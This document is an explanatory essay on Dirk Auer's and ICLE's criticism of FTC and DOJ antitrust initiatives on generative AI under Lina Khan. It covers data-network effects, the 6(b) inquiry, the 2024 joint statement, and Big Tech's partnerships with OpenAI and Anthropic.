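# Dirk Auer's criticism of US antitrust initiatives on AI under Lina Khan

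## What did the US agencies do about competition in AI, and where did Auer respond?

Two federal agencies enforce US antitrust law, the rules against cartels, monopolisation and mergers that weaken competition. They are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Lina Khan chaired until January 2025, and the Justice Department's (DOJ) Antitrust Division, which Jonathan Kanter headed in 2023 and 2024. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, both turned to generative AI, software that learns from large amounts of data to produce new text, images, audio or video. Their officials feared that firms already strong in search, online retail, smartphones and cloud computing would also come to control generative AI. Between June 2023 and July 2024, the agencies published warnings, ordered companies to hand over information, divided up a set of investigations and signed a joint statement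 with the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

One of the critics was Dirk Auer, director of competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research centre in Portland, Oregon. He joined ICLE in October 2018 and took his current post in January 2022 (ICLE, *ANNOUNCEMENT*, 2022). He holds a doctorate in competition law and innovation from the University of Liège, where he teaches European competition law as a guest professor (ICLE, *Dirk Auer*). *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Manne, Auer and colleagues, 2024) describes ICLE as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and gives its aim as competition law based on clear rules, precedent, evidence and sound economics. Scholars in this law and economics tradition judge legal rules by their economic effects. In antitrust, they usually ask whether a practice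 leaves consumers with higher prices or worse products, and they give little weight to a firm's size alone.

Auer began criticizing Khan before the AI debate started, on Truth on the Market, a blog where ICLE's writers often publish. His post "Lina Khan's Christmas Wish Is To Have Margrethe Vestager's Powers" discusses an FTC policy statement on unfair methods of competition. Vestager was then the European Union's competition commissioner.

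### The FTC's warnings of 2023

Two offices of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Bureau of Competition and the Office of Technology, published a blog post on generative AI on 29 June 2023, according to *Generating Scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Vinson & Elkins. In the post, FTC staff named three essential inputs for developers: data, skilled people and computing power. An established platform has years of data from its own users and refined tools for collecting more. Engineers with the right skills are scarce, so a powerful company has reason to keep them from leaving. Computing power depends on costly specialised chips, which most newcomers rent from a few cloud providers.

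The staff then described how a firm that controls one of these inputs could harm competition. It could sell its AI product only together with something customers already need, give rival developers worse terms on its cloud than it gives its own teams and partners, or buy young competitors. The staff thought that user feedback would make these problems worse, because a model that many people use can learn from them and improve, which attracts more users. Economists call this loop a data-network effect, and much of Auer's later criticism is about whether it is significant in AI.

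The FTC's staff qualified their concerns, writing that merely having large amounts of data is not unlawful. They also wrote that open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt, could increase competition if their quality caught up with that of proprietary models. But they warned that firms may offer open models at first, then restrict access once they have customers and data.

On 30 October 2023, as Mintz (2023) reported, the FTC returned to the subject in firmer terms in a comment to the US Copyright Office, which had asked for views on AI and copyright. The agency argued that the growing importance of AI might "further lock in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms", because those firms control computing power and large stores of training data and may have an incentive to use that control unlawfully. It also pointed out that large technology firms have the money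 to protect the users of their AI tools and to buy exclusive licences to copyrighted data, and added that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Auer and his co-authors quoted the passage on incumbents in their July 2024 filing and called the FTC "hypervigilant" about access to data.

### The 6(b) orders and Khan's case for acting early

On 25 January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about three multibillion-dollar partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry and compel companies to answer its questions. Such a study does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. The FTC asked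 for the agreements and the strategic reasons behind them, their practical effect on product releases and oversight rights, and the companies' own analyses of market shares and competitors. It also asked about competition for the inputs that AI developers need. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the study, and the companies had 45 days to reply.

The Microsoft deal shows why ordinary merger review was a poor fit for these arrangements. O'Brien (2024), in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*, traced the partnership to a $1 billion investment in 2019. Microsoft supplied the computing power to train OpenAI's models and received exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built. By early 2024 it also had a nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, insisted that "we definitely don't have control". Khan wanted to find out whether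 such ties gave dominant firms undue influence or privileged access even without control.

She asked so early because of the agencies' own record. "We are still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", she said, meaning the search engines, social networks and online marketplaces of the 2000s, and she did not want to repeat the mistakes of that time with AI. The concern is serious, because where a product improves with use, an early lead can keep growing until the market tips towards one or two firms. The FTC, in its preview of the January forum, called this a "market tipping moment". Courts work far more slowly. In the government's search case against Google, the business site Quartz noted, the parties made their closing arguments only in the fourth year of a lawsuit filed some two decades after Google's founding. By the time a court rules, most of the rivals that an order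 might have protected are gone, and a judge cannot bring them back. Several of the firms that came to dominate in the Web 2.0 era also own the cloud computing services that AI newcomers rent.

One supporter, McComiskey (2024), added in the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* that antitrust law had always allowed enforcers to examine any way in which companies compete or fail to compete, but that in recent years they had looked almost only at formal mergers and rarely at partnerships, licences or minority stakes. If that is right, an agency that waits for proof of harm may be too late to repair it. Asking for documents while the contracts are new risks much less, even if the deals turn out to be harmless.

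Auer seems to have made no separate filing on the 6(b) study. No title in his blog archive refers to it, although one post, "AI Partnerships and Competition: Much Ado About Nothing?", discusses the same kind of agreement. He did respond to Khan's reasoning. In *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (February 2024), Auer and Geoffrey Manne, ICLE's founder and president, quoted her remark about Web 2.0 and called the competition-policy world's response "deeply troubling". In its July filing, ICLE repeated the passage almost word for word and accused enforcers of reaching for existing tools before re-examining their assumptions about data.

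The direct comment on the FTC's inquiry came from Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), who spoke to the news outlet GZero. ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on the FTC's AI Investigation* excerpts his remarks. He agreed that Khan thought earlier technology acquisitions had received too little scrutiny, but faulted her for a "desire to bring any tech case, instead of good cases", citing the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchase of Within, a maker of virtual-reality fitness software. He also said that partnerships get no "special immunity" for having an unusual structure, although investments and joint ventures have often received, and should receive, more lenient treatment than mergers.

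Albrecht also observed that Big Tech companies now had to worry about the FTC whenever they made a major decision, which made investments more attractive than acquisitions. McComiskey's newsletter described such arrangements as tricks for dodging merger review. In both accounts, companies choose the form of a deal with the regulator in mind, but the accounts differ over whether the regulator should scrutinize these investments too.

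### The Stanford workshop and ICLE's filing

On 30 May 2024, the DOJ held a workshop with Stanford University titled "Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence" and invited written comments. Kanter told the audience that AI's need for large amounts of data and computing power can give already dominant firms a substantial advantage, and that feedback effects might let them control the new markets. He said the stakes went beyond economics to the health of society and free expression.

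ICLE replied on 15 July 2024, eight days before the joint statement, with a thirty-page filing by Manne, Auer, Kristian Stout, Lazar Radic and Mario Zuniga. It is the fullest statement on the subject that carries Auer's name, though no single sentence can safely be attributed to him alone. Manne and colleagues argued that worries about competition in AI "may be unwarranted". They discussed incumbents' supposed advantage in data, incumbents' partnerships with start-ups, and the difficulty of market definition, which in an antitrust case means deciding which products compete with one another. They urged the agencies to admit how little anyone yet knew about these markets and to concentrate on asking the right questions.

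That plan has no separate heading for computing power, though Kanter had named it alongside data, as had the FTC in both of its 2023 statements. An argument that data matters less than enforcers suppose does not address chips or cloud computing.

### The division of inquiries in June 2024

Between the workshop and ICLE's filing, the press learned that the two agencies had settled a long dispute over which would investigate which companies. According to the ABA Journal's *Regulators set the stage for AI antitrust battles*, the DOJ took Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the FTC took Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC had also opened an inquiry into a $650 million deal between Microsoft and the start-up Inflection AI, whose chief executive and many staff moved to Microsoft. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid having to report it to the government, as companies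 must for mergers worth more than $119 million. Microsoft said it had met its obligations.

Auer gave two interviews about the news, and they are the best evidence of his own views, as distinct from those of his co-authors. He told Al Jazeera that officials on both sides of the Atlantic were so keen to bring cases because they think, "rightly or wrongly", that they failed to act in the early years of Web 2.0 and that markets became more concentrated as a result. With that phrase, which appears in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Dirk Auer on the DOJ/FTC AI Antitrust Investigation*, he left open whether the officials are correct. Quartz's reporter paraphrased the same explanation and then added, without quotation marks or attribution, that an earlier crackdown would probably have produced more competition in search, retail and smartphones. Nothing in Auer's quoted words commits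 him to that claim, though readers could easily attribute it to him.

Auer doubted that a case against Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI would succeed in court, and gave Al Jazeera two reasons. Generative AI seemed to him "very, very competitive", which made it a poor target for antitrust. Deals with large technology firms also appeared to be extremely valuable to the start-ups, so longer approvals would slow research. The first reason describes the market in mid-2024 and applies only while the market stays that way. Auer accepted this limit when he told Quartz that he saw little of an antitrust issue "so long as that's the case". The second reason is a weaker answer to the FTC, because a deal can be valuable to the start-up that signs it and still shut out other developers.

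Auer told Quartz that he expected a case against Nvidia to focus on its own business practices, such as bundling chips with services or giving customers rebates. He expected a case involving Microsoft and OpenAI to focus on whether an incumbent had used agreements with a start-up to protect its position or gain control. He considered the case against OpenAI relatively weak. He also warned that the companies would have to spend heavily on compliance instead of on products. By contrast, Barry Barnett, an antitrust lawyer at Susman Godfrey, said in the same article that an investigation was likely to do significant good "whether a case gets brought or not".

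### The joint statement and the replies

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four authorities published a common position on generative AI and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build AI products. The signatories were Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Kanter and Khan. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, described three risks:

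- **Control of key inputs.** A small number of companies could exploit bottlenecks in specialised chips, computing power, data and expertise.
- **Entrenchment.** Large digital firms could shield themselves from disruption by AI or turn it to their advantage, for instance through their control of the channels by which AI services reach people and businesses.
- **Arrangements between key players.** Major firms could use partnerships and investments to undermine or co-opt the companies that threaten them.

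The four officials set out three principles to counter these risks. Fair dealing means firms with market power should not use tactics that exclude rivals. Interoperability means AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the officials promised to look closely at any claim that this would harm privacy or security. Choice means customers should be able to switch suppliers, and content creators should have more than one possible buyer. Under this principle, the officials also promised to check whether investments in newcomers were "sidestepping merger enforcement".

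The four authorities pledged to use their powers before such risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms", which is the argument Khan made about Web 2.0. They were otherwise cautious, accepting that some partnerships may not harm competition and that the technology's path was uncertain. Each authority would still make its own decisions, and together they announced no cases or new rules.

Two replies appeared on Truth on the Market within three weeks. In *U.S. Antitrust Enforcers Should Reject AI Interventionism*, published on 5 August, Alden Abbott (2024), a former general counsel of the FTC, wrote that the concerns were theoretical. He called on the DOJ and the FTC to disavow the statement because he expected it to discourage both investment in AI and joint projects between large platforms and small innovators. His demands went further than anything in the ICLE texts that bear Auer's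 name.

Truth on the Market published a reply, *Don't Believe the Hype (on Competition and AI)*, on 13 August 2024. It is listed under Auer's name in his archive, but the text refers to "Geoff and Dirk" in the third person, so at least one colleague probably helped write it. Much of it comes from earlier ICLE work. The pages on data follow the July filing to the DOJ, and the passage on partnerships quotes ICLE's response to a CMA consultation. *Don't Believe the Hype* summarised the three risks fairly. It argued in response that the technology giants had so far failed to turn their data into a lead over start-ups such as OpenAI, and that their stakes in AI developers were too small to give them control. It did not discuss fair dealing, interoperability or choice.

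They granted that anticompetitive conduct in AI was possible, but asked for more than "hypothetical risks" before an agency brings an enforcement action. The four officials had not brought one, but the writers objected to the threat of intervention. They thought the threat could do damage by itself, because a large platform that expects trouble whenever it works with a start-up may hold back, and OpenAI would then face fewer of the competitors best able to challenge it.

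## Why does Auer reject early action against incumbents' data advantages?

Auer's case against early intervention starts with an argument about data that he and Geoffrey Manne made in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* in February 2024. ICLE's July filing repeated most of it and added an argument that AI markets are hard to define. Manne and Auer think enforcers took a theory about search engines and social networks that had little evidence behind it even in those industries, and applied it to AI, a new industry whose early history contradicts it.

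The theory is the data-network effect, the loop between users and data that the FTC's staff had warned about. If the loop is strong enough, a newcomer with a better idea never catches up, because it lacks the data to make the idea work. The loop can also run across products. Hovenkamp explains in the *Network Law Review* that a firm can often use data from one product to improve others that rely on AI. On this view, Google could use what it has learned from search to improve its chatbots, and Meta could do the same with what it has learned from social networks.

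Enforcers had already acted on such fears. The European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, only if Google kept Fitbit's data out of its advertising business. When the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, it cited, among other things, Meta's data on users of its virtual-reality headsets. Manne and Auer found "little to no empirical evidence" for these concerns in economic research or the case files. They noted that the Furman Report, a 2019 review for the UK government, cited only two empirical studies in its section on incumbents' data advantage, and that the two contradicted each other.

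### Is data a barrier to entry?

Manne and Auer also object to the idea that data is a barrier to entry. Firms use data to make their products better or cheaper. If holding data counts as a barrier, then any improvement or price cut by an incumbent could count as one too, which they call "tantamount to an argument that competition itself is a cognizable barrier to entry". A law built on that idea would discourage firms from competing hard so that more of them could survive.

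This argument misses much of its target, because a barrier to entry is not itself a violation. Courts and agencies look at barriers to judge whether a firm with a large market share could keep it after raising prices or letting quality slip. A very efficient factory can be a barrier, but nobody concludes that its owner should close it. The violation, if there is one, is what a firm does to keep rivals out. In its search case, the DOJ alleged that Google's practices denied rivals the scale they needed to learn from users. It did not object to Google learning from its own users. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, shares ICLE's doubts about data but also holds that antitrust law targets conduct that excludes rivals, not ownership of a useful asset.

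Manne and Auer's objection is stronger against remedies, because an order to share data would take away an advantage that a firm may have earned by building a better product.

### How much does more data help?

The empirical argument is that data has diminishing returns. Past a certain point, more data adds little, so having the most matters less than having enough, and many firms may be able to get enough. Manne and Auer cite a 2019 review by the economist Catherine Tucker, which found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data, and their own 2021 review, which reached a similar conclusion. Both predate ChatGPT, so neither could draw on experience with today's large language models.

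However, Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, cite findings by OpenAI and others that the performance of those models improves with model size, training data and computing power according to a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cuts a model's error by roughly the same proportion. Returns diminish because each further gain takes twice as much new data as the last, but they do not stop. A firm with far more data than its rivals may therefore have only a modest advantage, though this could still decide which model customers choose if the models are otherwise close. Stucke and Ezrachi add that future models may need less data to get the best results.

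A newcomer may also find enough data without owning a platform. Manne and Auer point to public datasets, careful selection, and synthetic data, which is computer-generated to stand in for real examples. In their example, a user wants a picture of a basketball. A model trained on every public photo containing one may produce a cluttered image, while a model trained on fewer, better-chosen photos may do much better. The most useful data may also be specific to the task. Someone starting a travel business would learn more from the records of Kayak, a travel search site, than from Google's general profiles of its users.

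Some of the supporting examples are thin. Manne and Auer named GSM8K to show that OpenAI relied largely on public datasets, but GSM8K is a small set of school mathematics problems and reveals little about where most of a model's training text comes from. A study they quote on the value of better training methods involved a small model built for a few narrow tasks. They also quote Thibault Schrepel and Alex Pentland, who wrote in 2023 that companies with small datasets could now compete with larger ones. In the published version, *Competition between AI foundation models* (2025), Schrepel and Pentland describe strong competition but also want legal institutions to prevent "an ecosystem frozen by a handful of players".

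The broader claim, that training methods matter more than the quantity of data, has held up better. According to Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments, in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most training data. Records of people's past searches and posts are of limited use for building these environments.

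### OpenAI's early lead

OpenAI is the main example in both texts. Google and Meta had worked on AI for a decade, and Meta arguably had the world's largest database of real chats, yet a company few people had heard of released the first widely successful chatbot. In February 2024, Manne and Auer put ChatGPT's share at about 60% of "the market". The July filing more carefully described the same figure as a share of visits to online AI tools, and both texts included the caveat that reliable figures were hard to find. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's chatbot, Bard, had 19.5 million. Among image generators, Midjourney, OpenAI's Dall-E and Stable Diffusion had the most visits in August 2023, although Google and Meta owned enormous collections of pictures.

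The figure had risen to 69.9% by June 2024, according to *Don't Believe the Hype*, a post from that August. A Truth on the Market retrospective published more than a year later, *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, is further evidence that Auer co-wrote the post. In it, a colleague recalls that "Dirk Auer and I" had challenged the "hyperbolic and dystopian" narrative about AI, and both adjectives appear in the opening of the August post.

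The figures are good evidence for the limited claim that data from older platforms was not decisive. If it had been, Google or Meta should have taken the early lead, and they did not. But a single company with 60% or 70% of visits hardly suggests vigorous competition. If ChatGPT's users also help to improve it, OpenAI may be benefiting from the data-network effect after all. Manne and Auer partly concede this when they write that OpenAI was "acquiring a sizeable lead". They also allow that the incumbents' existing services might become an advantage once AI companies have to make money and operate at scale.

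### Would forced data sharing help consumers?

Even if data did give one firm too great a lead, Manne and Auer doubt that compulsory sharing would be a good cure. They rely on an economic model by Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, in which firms compete over time and improve their products by learning from customers' data. The model has two kinds of learning:

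- **Across-user learning** pools data from many customers. When people correct the suggestions of Grammarly, a writing assistant, the company can use the corrections to improve its advice to everyone.
- **Within-user learning** draws on one customer's repeated use, as when a service picks up a person's habits and preferences.

The size of a firm's advantage depends on the shape of its learning curve, how much data each side has already gathered and what customers believe. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, the economists Hagiu and Wright add that data-network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

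Whether mandatory data sharing helps consumers depends on how closely matched the firms are. A firm that wins a customer gains a sale now and data that will improve its product later, so closely matched firms have reason to compete for customers with low prices or free services. If the law makes the winner share the data, winning a customer is worth less, so both firms subsidise their customers less and consumers lose. When one firm is far enough ahead, consumers gain because sharing makes the laggard a more serious competitor.

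In their main text, Manne and Auer write only that data sharing "may sometimes dampen competition", and they discuss the case where it helps in a footnote. Yet their own figures look more like that case, since ChatGPT drew about ten times as many visitors as Bard in April 2023. This would have been an argument for making OpenAI share its data, though most critics of Big Tech did not have that in mind.

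In the model, privacy rules that make data harder to collect can also strengthen an incumbent, because an entrant has more left to learn and so loses more when learning slows down.

### Why ICLE wanted the agencies to wait

The July filing adds two arguments about timing. The first is that nobody yet knows the boundaries of AI markets. Manne and colleagues describe AI as a stack of layers, from chips and data to algorithms and finished applications, each of which may contain several markets. Many AI products also compete with alternatives that don't use AI. A language model that translates documents competes with human translators, and a system that analyses data competes with ordinary statistical methods. An agency that counted only AI products would therefore overstate their sellers' market power.

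Manne and colleagues would define the market by asking who the customers are and whether AI changes a product enough to make it a different one. An AI spell-checker probably stays in the same market as older spell-checkers, while a model that writes long, fluent texts may belong in a new one. They expect the answers to change as the technology does, and for now they regard market shares as a volatile guide.

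This is good advice for an agency preparing a lawsuit but a weaker reason for confidence, because someone who cannot define a market also cannot easily show that it is competitive. Auer and his colleagues nonetheless cited ChatGPT's share of "the market" and of "AI tools" when it suited their case. Markets are also harder to define at some layers of the AI stack than at others. Some customers may be able to use a human translator instead of a chatbot, but human labor cannot replace the chips a company needs to train a large model. Manne and colleagues accept that uncertainty does not mean "regulatory paralysis", and that agencies may sometimes have to study competitive effects directly instead of defining a market first.

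The filing's other argument about timing comes from the legal scholar Jonathan Barnett. An agency is most likely to forbid something harmless or useful when a market is young, because that is when it knows least about what a new practice does. Such false positives can also be harmful and hard to notice, because the loss consists of products that nobody ever builds. Two years later, Barnett (2026) still saw little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI.

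ICLE adds that holding back Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft could protect OpenAI, since those companies have the money, engineers and customers to challenge it. This is the most original part of the case, but it fits awkwardly with the rest, because the stronger incumbents' resources make them as challengers, the more reason there is to ask whether those resources would let them dominate later.

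The argument from mistakes also covers only the risk that an agency wrongly acts. An agency that knows little about a market may wrongly wait, too. Which error does more harm depends on whether the market can recover by itself. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, said in a 2026 policy brief that early action may hamper innovation and that late action may let concentration become entrenched.

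### The case for acting before the market tips

The competition law scholars Stucke and Ezrachi think digital markets rarely recover once they have tipped. "It is far easier to keep markets contestable than to try to restore contestability", they write. They attribute the power of today's largest platforms to fines that were too small and cases that took too long.

The feedback loop they describe differs from the one Manne and Auer attack because it runs on data from apps built on a model, not on old stores of search queries or social-media posts. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model usually connects to it through an API, an interface that passes users' requests to the model and returns its answers. The model's owner receives that data and can use it for further training. As the model improves, more developers build on it and send more data. The model may also adapt to each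 customer's preferences, which makes it harder to switch to another.

Contracts can reinforce this dependence. Stucke and Ezrachi found that OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, and that Google and Meta had similar restrictions. Developers could use these models to disrupt other industries, but not to challenge the companies that supplied them.

von Thun and Hanley (2024), in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, a US group that campaigns against monopolies, reach a similar conclusion. They grant that much of the core training material is public. But someone has to collect, clean and label it, and large firms can better afford the work, the licences and the lawsuits over copyright. Private data will matter more once developers have used up what is public. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*,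 takes this further and locates market power in control over how new data is generated and who gets access to it. A large existing dataset matters less in her account, so showing that old data has diminishing returns does not answer her.

ICLE's best reply is that firms usually get valuable data after they succeed. Uber had no customer data when it took on taxi companies that did, and OpenAI had no chatbot users before ChatGPT. Both got their data by building something people wanted. The July filing also quotes Susan Athey, the DOJ's former chief antitrust economist, who thought two or three open models of high enough quality might "be enough to constrain the for-profit LLMs" (large language models). Developers who can download a good model and run it themselves don't have to send their data to anyone.

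This reply does not apply to chips, computing power and expertise, the other inputs that the joint statement named. On these, ICLE mainly argues that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were designing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. Von Thun and Hanley see little benefit to anyone else, since the new chips belong to the same few companies that dominate cloud computing. According to figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, and the three largest cloud providers had 74% of the cloud market.

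### How the 2024 claims look in 2026

OECD figures running to April 2026 show both Big Tech incumbents and specialised AI companies on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years. ICLE was therefore right that incumbents could compete seriously with AI start-ups. The same result weakens its use of the incumbents' slow start as evidence, because firms that were merely late may have had important advantages all along. But the specialised companies are on the frontier too, so a developer can evidently reach it without an established platform's data.

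A model also usually stays on the frontier for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 to 47. If data gave the leader a growing advantage, the lead should have become harder to take. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, the firms are now more evenly matched than they were in 2024, so ICLE's warning against forced data sharing is more persuasive than when it was written.

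Prices have also fallen, by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026 on the OECD's quality-adjusted index. The index tracks the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. A customer's total bill may still rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task.

Abbott cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, in which the gap between the best closed and open models on some benchmarks shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. He infers that incumbents' data cannot be decisive, because otherwise the gap would have grown. But this gap does not separate incumbents from newcomers, because OpenAI, a newcomer, kept its best models closed, while Meta, which has some of the world's largest stores of personal data, gave its models away.

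The numbers on users are less reliable. The OECD notes that data on market shares is difficult to obtain, so there is no reliable update to the 69.9% figure from June 2024. Even if models perform about equally well, customers may not be evenly spread among them, because people may stay with a chatbot that knows their preferences or use whichever one comes with their phone or office software. The *Truth on the Market* retrospective concludes that durable market power in AI remains "elusive". The OECD's evidence on models largely supports this, but the OECD expects greater risks from concentration in chips and cloud computing, and from firms that operate at several layers of the industry at once.

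## Do Big Tech's investments in AI developers harm competition?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers, sell their own AI models, and have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies feared that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might keep scarce chips from the others, which antitrust lawyers call foreclosure. They also feared that the company might tie its partner so closely to its own cloud that rival cloud companies would lose a customer they needed to grow. Their third concern was that it might gain enough influence over a promising newcomer to stop it from becoming a competitor, which the joint statement of July 2024 called co-opting.

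ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression campaign group, argued in a submission to the CMA that these deals were all part of one strategy to bring "insurgent AI startups into their fold" before they became a threat. It added that Big Tech, knowing that enforcers were watching, had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny".

### Auer and Zúñiga's answer

On 9 May 2024 Manne, Auer and Mario Zúñiga, another ICLE scholar, sent the CMA comments on three deals it was looking at: Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Microsoft's investment in the French developer Mistral AI, and Microsoft's hiring of staff from Inflection AI. A week later, Auer and Zúñiga (2024) made the same case in a blog post, *AI Partnerships and Competition: Much Ado About Nothing?* ICLE's July filing to the DOJ repeated much of the argument.

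Auer and Zúñiga mainly argued that the large firms had bought minority stakes without control. Amazon had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, about 22% of its $18.4 billion valuation. Microsoft had put $16 million into Mistral, less than 1% of its $2.1 billion valuation. Reportedly, neither investor had received a board seat or special voting rights. Auer and Zúñiga wrote that all three deals involved minority stakes, but the Inflection deal does not fit this description, because by their own account Microsoft had hired two of Inflection's three founders and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence.

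An investor with a small shareholding has few votes, but contracts can also give it influence. A developer that gets most of its chips from one supplier, and whose contract stops it from going elsewhere, may have to listen to that supplier even if the supplier owns no shares. The CMA set out this reasoning in its decision on Mistral, one day after the blog post appeared. UK merger law can apply once a firm gains "material influence" over another, the lowest level of control it recognises. Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point* notes that the CMA had previously found such influence with a stake of only 16%, when Amazon invested in the food-delivery company Deliveroo. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) added that a contract for computing power or distribution could be enough if it made the developer dependent.

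The CMA agreed with Auer and Zúñiga on the facts about Mistral. Microsoft had contributed €15 million to a €120 million bond issue, and Nvidia had contributed more. Mistral got most of its computing power from other suppliers, could sell its models through Amazon's cloud, and could make business decisions without Microsoft's consent. But the test worried some technology companies. In *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, Hirst (2024) thought it was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large firm's investment in an AI developer. A fixed ownership threshold would be more predictable, but companies could design deals to stay below it.

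### Would a cloud company shut out its own customers?

Auer and Zúñiga also argued that Amazon and Microsoft had little reason to weaken competition among AI developers, because developers buy their cloud services. They contrasted the two companies with competitors that buy stakes in each other and so have less reason to compete. The argument works for a company that only sells computing power, but Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, so they compete with the developers they supply.

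The size of the stake also matters. If Amazon refused to supply chips to Anthropic's rivals, a 22% stake would give it roughly 22 cents of each extra dollar of profit that Anthropic made as a result, but Amazon would lose everything the rivals would have paid for the chips. It would usually lose more than it gained, which supports Auer and Zúñiga's argument. During a shortage, however, Amazon could sell the same chips to someone else and would lose little by turning a rival away.

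Besides pointing to the absence of harm, Auer and Zúñiga thought the money could help Anthropic and Mistral challenge OpenAI, and that a delay of several months could be harmful in such a fast-moving industry. In the July filing, Manne and colleagues added that large platforms can accept more risk and act faster than other investors, because the sums are small relative to their own value. Their existing data centres also let a start-up expand sooner and more cheaply. This is a good argument for Amazon's deal with Anthropic, but it does not justify Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which was already the market leader.

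The filing also mentions hold-up, a problem that arises when two firms make investments that are useful only within their partnership. If Amazon designs a chip around Anthropic's needs and Anthropic rewrites its software to run on that chip, neither can easily use its work elsewhere. Once they have spent the money, either side can demand better terms, and if both expect this, they may invest too little. A contract cannot cover every future dispute, but if Amazon owns part of Anthropic, it bears part of any loss it causes Anthropic, so it has less reason to press Anthropic for better terms.

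This explanation is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with ICLE's claim that the stakes give investors no control. Manne and colleagues cite the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, who argue that ownership helps because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. A non-voting stake gives Amazon a share of the profits but no such right, and it does nothing to stop Anthropic from pressing Amazon for better terms.

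### What the FTC found in the contracts

ICLE's writers had only public information about these deals, whereas the FTC could demand the contracts. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025, the last month of Khan's chairmanship. They had studied three partnerships, and only Amazon's with Anthropic was among the deals ICLE had defended.

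The staff used documents and answers that the five companies supplied up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. They did not collect evidence from other developers or cloud companies, and they offered no view on whether anyone had broken the law. They withheld confidential details, so many of their findings refer to "one" cloud company without naming it.

According to public reports cited by the staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. That comes to $24.3 billion, or "more than $20 billion" in the words of the FTC's technology blog. In return, the cloud companies received several kinds of rights:

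- **Revenue.** The investors held equity or rights to profits, and reportedly also shared in the income from their partners' models. Some of the companies recognised that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright.
- **Consultation and control.** At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The staff found that investors varied in how far they used such rights.
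- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud.

The developers also promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement the staff called circular spending. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon had initially invested. It also reportedly agreed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. The documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. One cloud company had said publicly, however, that it negotiated the two separately.

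### The FTC staff's three concerns

Staff worried first that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and skilled people. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Another document described a few large customers who had steep discounts and were hoarding scarce processors. Developers without a contract reported waits of several months. These accounts are evidence of a shortage, not of foreclosure, because chips would have been scarce even without the partnerships. But the shortage means that a cloud company could have turned rivals away at little cost to itself.

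They also thought the partnerships could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers. Spending commitments and exclusivity clauses are obstacles, and so is reliance on a supplier's technology. Amazon and Google offer their AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips may have to rewrite software as well as move its data. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and it seems to have still been moving some of them 17 months later.

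The staff's remaining concern was that cloud companies could learn sensitive information about their partners, including how they built models, how many customers they had and how much they earned. One cloud company planned to use its partner's model output to train its own models. Another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. Such knowledge could help a cloud company build better data centres, but also copy a competitor.

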